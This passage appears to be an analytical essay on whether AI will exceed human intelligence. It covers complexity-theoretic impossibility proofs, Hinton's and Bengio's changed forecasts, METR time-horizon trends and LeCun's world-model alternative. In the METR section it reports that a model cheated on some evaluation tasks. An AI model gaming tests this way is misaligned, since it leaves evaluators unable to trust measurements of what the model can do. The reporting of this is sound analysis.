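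Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that, in a randomly drawn situation s, the program picks one of the behaviours B_s that a human might show. The fraction on the right is the chance of doing so by guessing at random among all possible behaviours B. If there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them are human-like, guessing works 1% of the time. The program has to beat that by only a small margin ε, which may shrink as the length n of the situation descriptions grows, though not too quickly. Ingenia also doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success is not negligible.

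Van Rooij and colleagues prove that no fast method can meet even this low standard. They do so by linking Ingenia's task to a problem already known to be intractable:

1. Someone supplies a stream of examples, each a string of 0s and 1s with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, efficient program predicts every label perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than a coin toss. The problem is to find out which.
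2. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this problem is intractable.
3. Suppose Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, run her method several times, and test the resulting programs on new examples.
4. If the best program clearly beat a coin toss, a perfect predictor would have to exist. If not, she could conclude that there was none.
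5. She would then have a fast solution to Hirahara's problem, which contradicts his result. So she cannot have a fast learning method.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They extend this to individual abilities such as reasoning, language and perception, because each also has to cope with an unlimited range of situations.

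In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy found a gap in the third step. Ingenia's method is supposed to work on records of human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings and labels. A method could work well on records of human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary data. The proof does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern a computer can efficiently generate, but computer scientists have known this in general terms since the 1980s.

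To show that the argument must contain a mistake, Guerzhoy applies it to tasks other than human behaviour. It would also "prove" that no computer can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, the collection used in the 2012 contest that made deep learning famous, or even to tell dark pictures from bright ones. The mistake is like concluding that nobody can solve a newspaper Sudoku because Sudoku is intractable for grids of unlimited size.

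Real data have a structure that makes them easier to learn. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, so a learner can ignore most of the patterns that are mathematically possible. Researchers can also choose a network whose design suits the data, as they did for images. Van Rooij and colleagues might try to repair the proof by pointing out that people sometimes follow very complicated procedures, such as encrypting a message. Guerzhoy answers that people usually do this with pen and paper, and that the task may become much easier if the data include the written steps. He argues that nobody has proved human behaviour impossible to learn, without claiming to have proved that it can be learned.

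In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. If producing creatures that use language is intractable for any physical process, then either an astronomically unlikely event happened on Earth, or most computer scientists are wrong about which problems are intractable. This argument works well against the view that minds are too hard to make by any means. It works less well against van Rooij and colleagues, because their theorem is about learning from records of human behaviour, and evolution did not use such records.

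Even a repaired proof would not rule out machines exceeding people, because the theorem concerns resemblance to people. A chess program that beats every grandmaster often plays moves that no grandmaster would consider, and these could count as failures by Ingenia's standard. The software that checked the Riemann proof tested whether each step was valid, regardless of whether a human would have thought of it. Developers can train a system on whether its answers are right rather than whether they look human. This works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming, and less well for work such as diplomacy or raising children.

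### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a closed room with a rulebook. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to match the symbols and copy out others in reply. The replies are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his replies. Searle concluded that a computer cannot understand language merely by running a program, since it too only manipulates symbols.

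Many philosophers, including Chalmers, reject this conclusion. But even if Searle is right, he has not shown that machines cannot outperform people, because his thought experiment assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If one of those answers described a cure for a disease, the cure would work whether or not anyone in the room understood it. Chalmers therefore defines intelligence by behaviour in his argument and sets Searle's objection aside.

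Some critics who say a system "doesn't really understand" mean that it will fail on unfamiliar problems. That claim is different from Searle's, and tests can settle it. Searle's claim matters more for whether a machine could be conscious, or whether people could have moral obligations to it.

### What the three winners have said

Hinton's doubts had been about when machines would become smarter than people. He told The New York Times in May 2023 that he had once expected this to be 30 to 50 years away or even further off, but no longer did. In an essay the same month, Bengio made almost the same argument as the one above. He wrote that brains are biological machines, so human-level machine intelligence is possible, and that a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people because of its technical advantages.

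LeCun has accepted the possibility just as clearly, although his scepticism about current AI can suggest otherwise. In 2017 he told The Wall Street Journal that researchers were still decades away from machines that match human intelligence (Castellanos, 2017, *Facebook AI Chief Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away*). Around 2023 the newsletter TuringPost quoted him as saying "There is no question that machines will become smarter than humans", in every domain in which humans are smart. He called it "a question of when and how, not a question of if". In April 2024 he repeated that machines would eventually surpass people.

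Yann LeCun said in a lecture at Columbia University that human-level machine intelligence was possible and desirable, according to Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence*. If he is also right that human intelligence is specialised, that is one more reason to doubt that machines are limited to the human level.

At a summit in India in February 2026, LeCun was less sure that he would live to see superintelligence. When asked whether it would arrive soon, he replied, "Possibly not in mine", meaning his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype*.

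## Why Hinton and Bengio came to expect machines smarter than people

Until 2023, Hinton and Bengio also thought that machines smarter than people were far off. Both changed their minds in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune reported that Hinton told MIT Technology Review he had "suddenly switched" his views and that the machines were already "very close" to human intelligence. Bengio told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" as he saw his life's work become a threat. He was already the first signatory of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

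Hinton and Bengio had different reasons, and a reader could accept either one and reject the other. Hinton came to believe that digital computers have an advantage over brains in learning. Bengio had thought that AI lacked one crucial ability, deliberate reasoning, and he stopped assuming that this would remain true.

### Mortal and immortal computers

Hinton had always believed that making AI work more like the brain would make it smarter. In an interview excerpted by CEOInterviews, he recalls suddenly realising that digital systems have something "much better than our brains". He explained his reasoning in "Two Paths to Intelligence", a lecture in Cambridge on 25 May 2023. The abstract appears in CSER's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

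One path is the ordinary digital computer. Its parts act as reliable on-off switches, so a program gives the same result on any machine that can run it. That reliability requires precise manufacturing and a lot of energy.

The other path is analog. An electrical component can multiply two numbers by letting a current through, because the current equals the voltage times the component's conductance. This takes very little power, but no two cheap components are exactly alike. A learning procedure could tune each component to suit its quirks, much as a brain tunes its own connections while running on about 20 watts, but the settings would be useless in any other device. Hinton calls this "mortal" computation because the knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

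A mortal computer can pass on what it has learned only by teaching. The younger machine learns to imitate the older one's outputs, which Hinton describes as "a slow and painful process". People also have to teach, because a teacher cannot copy connection strengths into a pupil whose brain is wired differently. When the teacher says which of a thousand kinds of object a picture shows, the pupil receives at most ten bits of information, equivalent to the answers to ten yes-or-no questions.

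Digital networks can skip the teaching:

1. Engineers load the same weights onto thousands of machines.
2. Each copy works through different data and calculates how it would change its weights.
3. The machines exchange these changes and average them.
4. Every copy applies the average, so all of them are identical again.

Suppose two copies of a network each have two weights, both set to 1. Training on one copy's data would raise the first weight by 0.8, and training on the other's would raise the second by 0.4. Averaging these changes across the copies gives 0.4 and 0.2, so both copies end up with weights of 1.4 and 1.2. Each now reflects the other's data as well as its own. Averaging halves the changes, but engineers can make up for that with a bigger step. With the usual training rule, the result is exactly what one network would have calculated from all the data together.

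### Hinton's numbers

Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. That fits a common estimate that English carries about one bit per letter, allowing for how predictable many letters are, since a 20-word sentence has roughly 100 letters. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he says that copies of a network with a trillion connections exchange "of the order of a trillion bits" when they average their weights, which is as much information as ten billion sentences. A person speaking one sentence every five seconds nonstop would need about 1,600 years to convey that much.

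The comparison overstates the machines' advantage, because many of the weight changes are tiny or repeat one another. But even if only one bit in a thousand were new, the copies would still share ten million times as much information as a sentence does. In the abstract of his later *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* at the University of Bristol, Hinton uses the safer phrase "millions of times more efficient".

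Hinton also compares chatbots with the brain by size. He told the interviewer Scott Pelley, in an exchange reposted by Digital Scholarship, that the biggest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections and a human brain has about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do". In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) estimates that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. If the factor is a thousand, each connection in the chatbot holds 100,000 times as much as one in the brain. Hinton infers that the machines have a better way of getting knowledge into their connections. He credits backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each connection's weight affects the error), which scales up much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

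### Does pooling knowledge make a better thinker?

Companies train large models much as Hinton describes. Many processors work on different batches of data and average their proposed changes to the weights after every step. Without this, no company could train a model on trillions of tokens. For now, the sharing mostly stops once a model is in use, though nothing in the hardware requires this. The copies that answer users generally keep their weights fixed, so a copy that learns the quirks of one firm's software cannot pass that knowledge to the others. Developers can add records of its work to the training data for a later model, but that takes far longer than exchanging weights. If copies train separately for a long time, their weights also diverge, and averaging them works less well.

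A more serious objection is that Hinton's numbers mix up how much a system stores per connection with how much it learns from each example. Someone who read 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, for 80 years would get through about 3.5 billion words. Ten trillion tokens, a realistic amount for training a large model, is almost 3,000 times as much. So chatbots may know thousands of times more than a person because they have read thousands of times more. They store a great deal per connection, but they don't learn more than people do from each example. LeCun points to the same weakness when he compares AI with teenagers learning to drive.

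The brain has the opposite problem. A life of 80 years lasts about 2.5 billion seconds, so the brain has 40,000 connections to tune for every second of experience. It needs a learning procedure that gets the most out of scarce experience, while a chatbot needs one that packs a vast amount of text into relatively few connections. Hinton's comparison doesn't show which procedure would work better if both had the same data.

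Hinton's best reply is that machines and people will never have the same data. If 10,000 robots can practise at once and pool the results, it hardly matters that each learns more slowly than a child. Pooling works where experience is easy to collect, but it helps much less where experience is rare or slow, as with a drug trial that takes ten years however many copies of a system share the result.

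The comparison with "any one person" also leaves out how people solve hard problems. They divide the work and write down the results, so a profession knows far more than any of its members. But a specialist can miss an idea from a field they have never studied, and a system that has read everything is less likely to. On the morning of a talk Hinton gave in New York in May 2026, an AI proved a conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős using a branch of mathematics that nobody had thought to apply to it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton was delighted. This is only one case, but it illustrates how broad knowledge can improve thinking.

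At the same event, Hinton gave a second argument, based on AlphaGo, which first learned to imitate expert Go players and then became far better by playing against itself. Hinton thinks a language model can do something similar with its beliefs. It could reason from some of them to a conclusion, find that the conclusion contradicts another belief, and learn that something needs correcting. He expects this to make models "hugely smarter without a lot more data".

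A contradiction shows that at least one belief is wrong, but not which. Suppose a model believes that all mammals give birth to live young, that the platypus is a mammal, and that the platypus lays eggs. The model could restore consistency by wrongly deciding that the platypus is not a mammal. A set of beliefs can also be consistent and false. In Go the rules settle who won, and in mathematics software can check a proof, but most other claims have to be checked by observation. Hinton's argument is therefore strongest for mathematics, where he predicted that AI would surpass the best mathematicians within a decade. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis six months later supports his prediction, but it is weaker evidence about fields without a proof checker.

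Neither argument shows when machines will become smarter than people. Computers could already copy and average weights long before 2023, at a time when Hinton still thought such machines were 30 years or more away. To support a forecast of "within ten years", he needs evidence about how fast the machines are improving, in addition to the claim that digital learners have an advantage.

### Bengio and the missing "System 2"

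The psychologist Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast, effortless thinking (System 1), like recognising a friend's face, from slow, deliberate thinking (System 2), like multiplying 17 by 24. Before 2023, Bengio argued that deep learning had become good at System 1 but still lacked most of System 2. He gave a lecture on this gap in 2019 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. If closing the gap required a new idea, nobody could predict when that idea would come, and machines smarter than people could seem far off.

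Hinton was less troubled by the same distinction. In Persuasion's *Geoffrey Hinton on Artificial Intelligence*, he says early AI researchers began with logic because reasoning seemed to make people special. He considers it much better to begin with perception and intuition, which people share with other animals, and says, "Once you have solved that, reasoning comes next." On this view, one would expect a young technology to be weak at reasoning.

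Bengio changed his mind because of ChatGPT, before anyone had closed the gap in reasoning. In 2023, he judged that progress had been much faster than he had expected, and that the remaining progress might be fast too. Most of the evidence about reasoning came later. OpenAI did not release o1, its first "reasoning model", until late 2024, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

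A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, then add them to get 408. It can use each step in the next, and it can spend more computation on a harder problem by writing more steps. Developers train it by giving it problems with known answers, letting it make many attempts, and using software to check the results. Training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely.

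Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, call these models a major advance, particularly on problems whose answers are easy to check. Between the start of 2025 and October, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take experts hours or days, rose from about 10% to 25%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers more than 100 fields, it rose from 5% to 25%. Developers achieved these gains largely without bigger training runs, which Bengio and his co-authors took as a sign that other clever techniques remain to be found and that AI is more likely to keep improving than to level off. At least in mathematics, AI did keep improving over the following year, and by September 2026 models had reached 94% on FrontierMath, the writer Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026).

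Bengio argued in his May 2023 essay that brains are biological machines. His case that no known barrier remains also rests on the progress since then, which suggests that a new training method overcame the practical obstacle he had taken most seriously.

Researchers usually discover barriers by running into them, so a lack of known barriers is only weak support for a forecast of success. The new training also works best where software can check the answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics and may not extend to tasks that are harder to check. Deliberate reasoning may be several abilities, of which machines have so far gained the ones that are easiest to check.

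Bengio can accept all this because he claims less than Hinton does. Sharma (2026), in *Davos 2026*, paraphrases him as saying in January 2026 that people must plan for scenarios in which AI reaches human level within the next decade. Such planning requires only a serious chance that no barrier will turn up, and a date would add false precision. He is firmer about relative speed, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), published in February, that AI is still advancing much faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

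### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurement of this speed comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the "time horizon". The researchers timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model is expected to complete in half of its attempts. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

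To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. One simple version is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model completes half of the two-hour tasks, 80% of the half-hour tasks and 20% of the eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

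These are the 50% horizons that Lee lists, together with a later figure for GPT-6 Astra from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*:

| Model | Release | Human time for the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
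| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November and used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal, it puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

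At that pace the horizon grows tenfold in a year. A horizon of 40 hours today would reach 400 hours at the end of 2027 and 4,000 hours, about two years of full-time work, at the end of 2028. If it doubled every seven months, the older pace, it would reach only about 430 hours by the end of 2028. Hinton's range of three to ten years looks cautious compared with the faster projection.

### Why extrapolating the trend may mislead

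METR's measurements became less reliable as the results became more impressive. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and failed too few to establish an upper limit. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR tested in June 2026, also cheated on some tasks. Its horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust. The tasks added in November let METR measure longer horizons, but it had to estimate how long people would need for them.

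The tasks are also tidier than most work. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and software can mark the results. The people METR timed were new to each task, so they were more like newly hired contractors than employees who know the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do every job, and that horizons across all valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within METR's tasks, length only roughly predicts whether AI will succeed. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

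In November, METR tested judgment directly. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A trend in checkable tasks could continue for years without showing when machines will be able to decide which problems are worth working on. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* had made a similar complaint about the original study, which many people took to confirm that AGI was five years away.

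The strongest evidence against forecasts based on METR's horizons comes from inside the AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares those forecasts with records of real research work. Employees' AI agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The forecasters' horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google one. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

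If real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would matter little, because it amounts to five doublings, or 18 months at the latest pace. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing the 80% horizon at OpenAI, which grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

The choice of an 80% success rate matters because agents are taking on longer tasks faster than they are becoming reliable at short ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the horizon at a 23% success rate more than doubled in seven months. A company can use an agent that fails half the time if its results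 are easy to check, but it can't leave that agent in charge. OpenAI's agents also succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve its models.

The trend could also speed up. Hinton expects systems that write their own code and make themselves smarter, and the first signs of this may be visible. METR estimates that Anthropic's internal index of capability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Spending cannot keep multiplying indefinitely, so their explanation gives less reason to expect runaway progress.

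METR finds that steady doubling fits its past data better than the alternatives it tried, and it sees no slowdown. But growth that will eventually level off looks almost the same early on as growth that won't, and small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The task-length trend is good evidence that machines will do much longer pieces of checkable work within a year or two, though it is weaker evidence about when they will outdo people in general.

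### The dates they have given since 2023

Hinton's estimates have become shorter, though he has not always estimated the same thing:

| Date | Hinton | Bengio |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Machines are "very close" to human intelligence | No date |
| January 2026 | | Plan for human-level AI within a decade |
| May 2026 | Better than the best mathematicians within a decade; a match for Einstein perhaps within 20 years | |
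| August 2026 | Smarter than people at everything in "the next few to 20 years", "probably less" | |
| November 2026 | More intelligent than people in 3 to 10 years | No date |

Hinton gave the August estimate at a conference in Las Vegas, which The Current covered in *AI pioneers are split on the technology's risk to jobs*. He gave the November one on the television programme *Firing Line with Margaret Hoover*, as Amar Ujala reported. Between the two, the upper end of his range fell from 20 years to 10. Part of the change may come from a difference in wording, since being smarter "at everything" is a higher standard than being more intelligent overall.

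The word "superintelligence" adds to the confusion because Hinton and Bostrom define it differently. In October 2026, Hinton said that it "means smarter than people", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. A machine could meet that standard years before it met Bostrom's much stricter one. It might even do so before it matched Einstein, which Hinton had said in May could take up to 20 years.

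He does appear to have moved, whatever the wording. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November, he said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed, as Field reports. (Field calls these lectures the inaugural ones, but Toronto had also hosted Hinton Lectures in November 2025.)

Bengio spoke to CBS News later that month and still did not name a year. He and Hinton may disagree less about timing than they appear to in the table. Someone who thinks human-level AI has an even chance of arriving within ten years could give Hinton's range as a best guess or, like Bengio, ask governments to prepare for the possibility.

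## Why LeCun thinks language models will not get there

Hinton and Bengio changed their forecasts because of what language models proved able to do. LeCun looks instead at how the models work, and expects their progress to stop short of human intelligence. He uses them and considers them valuable, according to 鉅亨網's *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, a Taiwanese report on a 2026 interview. He has given three main reasons for calling them a dead end: their errors add up, text holds too little data, and it leaves out the physical world.

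### Errors that add up

In talks from 2023 onwards, LeCun argued that a system that writes one token after another is bound to go wrong in long answers:

1. Each token has some chance e of taking the answer off course.
2. An answer that has gone off course never gets back.
3. So an answer of n tokens is right with probability (1 − e)^n, which falls towards zero as n grows.

If e, the chance that any given token makes the answer wrong, is 1%, a 100-token answer is right 37% of the time and a 1,000-token answer about 0.004% of the time. Better training lowers e, but this only moves the problem to longer answers. With e a hundred times smaller, a 1,000-token answer is right 90% of the time, but a 100,000-token answer is right less than 0.005% of the time.

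The calculation is correct if every token is equally risky, errors are independent and none can be repaired. But many tokens carry almost no risk, such as the second half of a long word, so a long answer may have only a few places where a mistake is a real risk. Errors also cluster. Suppose a model gets 1% of its tokens wrong on average, but all the mistakes fall in the one answer in ten whose subject its training data covers poorly. Then 90% of its 1,000-token answers contain no mistakes.

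The assumption about repair matters most, because reasoning models can check their work and try again. Suppose a model writes a 1,000-token answer in ten pieces of 100 tokens, and a checker can tell whether each piece is right. With e still at 1%, one attempt at a piece succeeds 37% of the time, so at least one of ten attempts succeeds 99% of the time. All ten pieces then come out right about 90% of the time, but the model has to write up to ten times as much.

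OpenAI's research agents provide a rough test. If errors simply accumulated, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, so the agents' 46% on tasks of two to four hours would fall to 21% on tasks twice as long. It actually fell to 35%, a much smaller drop than the formula implies.

In a more recent version of the argument, LeCun says that a language model has no built-in way to verify what it writes. That hardly matters when other software checks the work. Nobody could write the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof without a mistake, but Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can fix it. The problem matters more when the model has to judge its own work. If it catches and fixes nine errors in ten, the error rate per token, e, drops from 1% to 0.1%, but a 1,000-token answer is still right only 37% of the time. The weakness is therefore real in fields without a reliable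 checker, but the argument doesn't show that it is permanent.

### How much a four-year-old has seen

The second argument compares a language model with a small child. 杨 (2026), in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能*, reports the version LeCun was giving in November 2026:

- A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in its first four years, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That makes 115 terabytes.
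- A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about 3 bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes.

LeCun rounds both totals to 100 terabytes. That is nearly all the text publicly available on the internet, and a child takes in as much data just by looking around. In February, he said that people upload the same amount to YouTube roughly every 30 minutes, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. He concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

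But bytes measure storage space, which is a poor guide to how much there is to learn. By LeCun's count, a child who stares at a white wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes. That is as much data as 2.4 billion tokens of text, more than most people read in a lifetime, yet the child learns almost nothing from it. Text holds far more to learn per byte, because it records what people have already concluded from what they saw. The sentence "Dropped glasses usually break" takes about 30 bytes, while video of enough falling glasses to show this would take gigabytes. Repetition does help a network that learns by prediction, since it can only predict what follows a pattern. But its learning then depends on which patterns the data contain, which a count of bytes doesn't measure.

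Children blind from birth receive none of the 115 terabytes of visual data. Some of their skills develop later, but blindness alone doesn't stop them from learning to talk, reason and find their way around a house, so human intelligence doesn't require that data. Text alone may still not be enough, because blind children also hear, touch things and feel what happens when they push them. Their development undermines LeCun's argument from the amount of visual data, but it is compatible with his broader view that a mind needs contact with the world.

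The comparison also raises a problem for LeCun's own research. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes, LeCun and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of video. That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet the model is far from matching a four-year-old's abilities. Children must have some advantage besides the amount they see, perhaps a better way of learning, a head start from evolution, or the chance to act on what they see.

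Even if the data argument were sound, it would apply only to text. Developers now train many leading models on images and sound too, and could add far more video. In his third argument, LeCun explains why he thinks this won't be enough.

### What language leaves out

At Davos in January 2026, LeCun said that language models have succeeded "because language is easy" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). A language model works with a fixed list of tokens, so it can give each possible next token a probability. It cannot do that for the next frame of a video, which has far too many possibilities. Even for a small grey picture of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 shades, the number of possible versions has about 158,000 digits. In a lecture covered by ZDNet Korea (2025, *얀 르쿤 "5년 내 LLM 한계…AI의 다음 혁명은 월드 모델*), LeCun argued that a model that tries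 to predict every pixel tends to produce a blur.

He connects this to planning. To act well, he says, a system must predict what its actions will do, but a language model predicts only what people would write about them, so it cannot plan reliably. His example is someone who asks whether to walk to a car wash 100 metres away. Many models recommend walking because it is close, even though the car has to get there too. In the interview that 鉅亨網 covers, LeCun said that a model's written reasoning compares plans by how good the text sounds, rather than by how they would change the world.

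LeCun's main evidence comes from robotics. He told an audience in India that language models pass bar exams but no robot can do what a house cat can, and that imitating recordings of human drivers has not produced a fully self-driving car (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). Developers have extended language models to take in camera images and output robot movements. LeCun says these models have basically failed, because each new task needs many demonstrations and a change of lighting or camera angle can ruin the result.

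MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling agrees with part of this. 김 (2026), in *오픈AI 노엄 브라운 “지금 AI 평가는 틀렸다”…한국에 던진 경고*, reports that she considers it unrealistic to train a general-purpose robot on every situation it might meet. She wants robots to understand cause and effect so they can adapt from a few examples. But she would do this by combining deep learning with classical robotics, which is not LeCun's plan.

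In Seoul, LeCun applied his point about prediction to any system that acts in "the real world or the digital world" (The Korea Times). The claim now looks wrong for the digital world, where AI agents can complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person a week. One of his premises must therefore be wrong for software. Either the models predict the effects of their code well enough, or an agent can do without good predictions by running the program, reading the error message and trying again.

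The argument works better for the physical world, where a driverless taxi that mistakes a red light for a green one may not get a second attempt. Sebastian Thrun, who led the team that became Google's self-driving car project, makes this point in Việt Nam News' *Google X founder sees physical AI reshaping industries and labour*, but he is more hopeful than LeCun. Thrun says self-driving cars were "painful" to build but eventually worked, and that robots are now starting to handle laundry and load dishes, though they are "not perfect yet". LeCun's examples show where machines were weak in 2026, but not whether they will stay weak without a new design, which LeCun has spent years working on.

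### Predicting the gist instead of the pixels

LeCun described his alternative in June 2022, in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The design centres on a world model, which predicts what an action would lead to. One part of the system scores how bad each predicted situation would be, and another searches for actions with better scores. The system can therefore test an action in its model before taking it. A language model could still handle conversation and tasks such as coding.

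He proposes to build the world model with a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A JEPA predicts an abstract representation of what comes next, meaning a list of numbers that summarises the scene, instead of predicting pixels or words. Someone who pushes an open bottle of water knows that it may tip over but not which way it will fall. A JEPA can keep the part that is predictable and drop the rest. A version that takes actions into account learns like this:

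1. A network called the encoder turns the current video frame into a representation.
2. A second network, the predictor, takes this representation and an action, and guesses the next representation.
3. The encoder turns the actual next frame into a representation.
4. Training reduces the distance between the guess and the actual one.

Under this procedure, an encoder that gives the same numbers for every frame makes every guess perfect but leaves the model useless. Researchers call this "collapse", and preventing it has been one of the main difficulties with JEPAs. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), another paper LeCun co-wrote, adds a second training goal that pushes the representations to spread out in a bell-shaped cloud, which is impossible if the encoder gives the same numbers for every frame.

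To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as z_goal and looks for the sequence of actions that makes this distance as small as possible:

‖ẑ_H − z_goal‖²

Here ẑ_H is the representation that the model predicts after H actions. A program tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the best, tries variations on those, and repeats. The robot then carries out only the first action or two, looks at the scene again, and makes a new plan.

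It has to look again because errors add up in world models too, which Assran and colleagues list among their model's limitations. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) tested several models on a type of robot arm that was not in their training data, scoring their predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect. LeWorldModel's score fell from 0.62 for predictions one step ahead to 0.49 for six steps, while a newer JEPA's fell only from 0.97 to 0.94. So the first argument against language models also applies to LeCun's alternative, and frequent checking is the remedy for both. A robot has an advantage here, because looking at the world is often a more reliable check than rereading an answer.

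### What JEPA models have achieved

The best-documented test on real robots is still V-JEPA 2. After the training on internet video, Assran and colleagues taught a predictor the effects of a robot arm's movements from less than 62 hours of recordings. They then installed it on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in those recordings, and showed it pictures of the result they wanted. For comparison they used Octo, a model trained to imitate demonstrations. Each model had ten attempts per task in each laboratory:

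| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and put it down elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and put it down elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

In one of the laboratories, the researchers also tested Cosmos, a world model that generates video. It took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2, and never moved the cup or the box to its destination. This supports LeCun's view that predicting every pixel wastes effort. But the researchers made few attempts, and for the last two tasks they also gave V-JEPA 2 pictures of the intermediate stages. They tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

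Newer work has dealt with some of the weaknesses. LeWorldModel has only 15 million weights and trains on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It plans up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large, ready-made vision network. In simulations, its prediction error jumped when an object teleported but rose much less when one changed colour, which suggests that it learned something about how objects move. Maes and colleagues say it can plan only a short way ahead.

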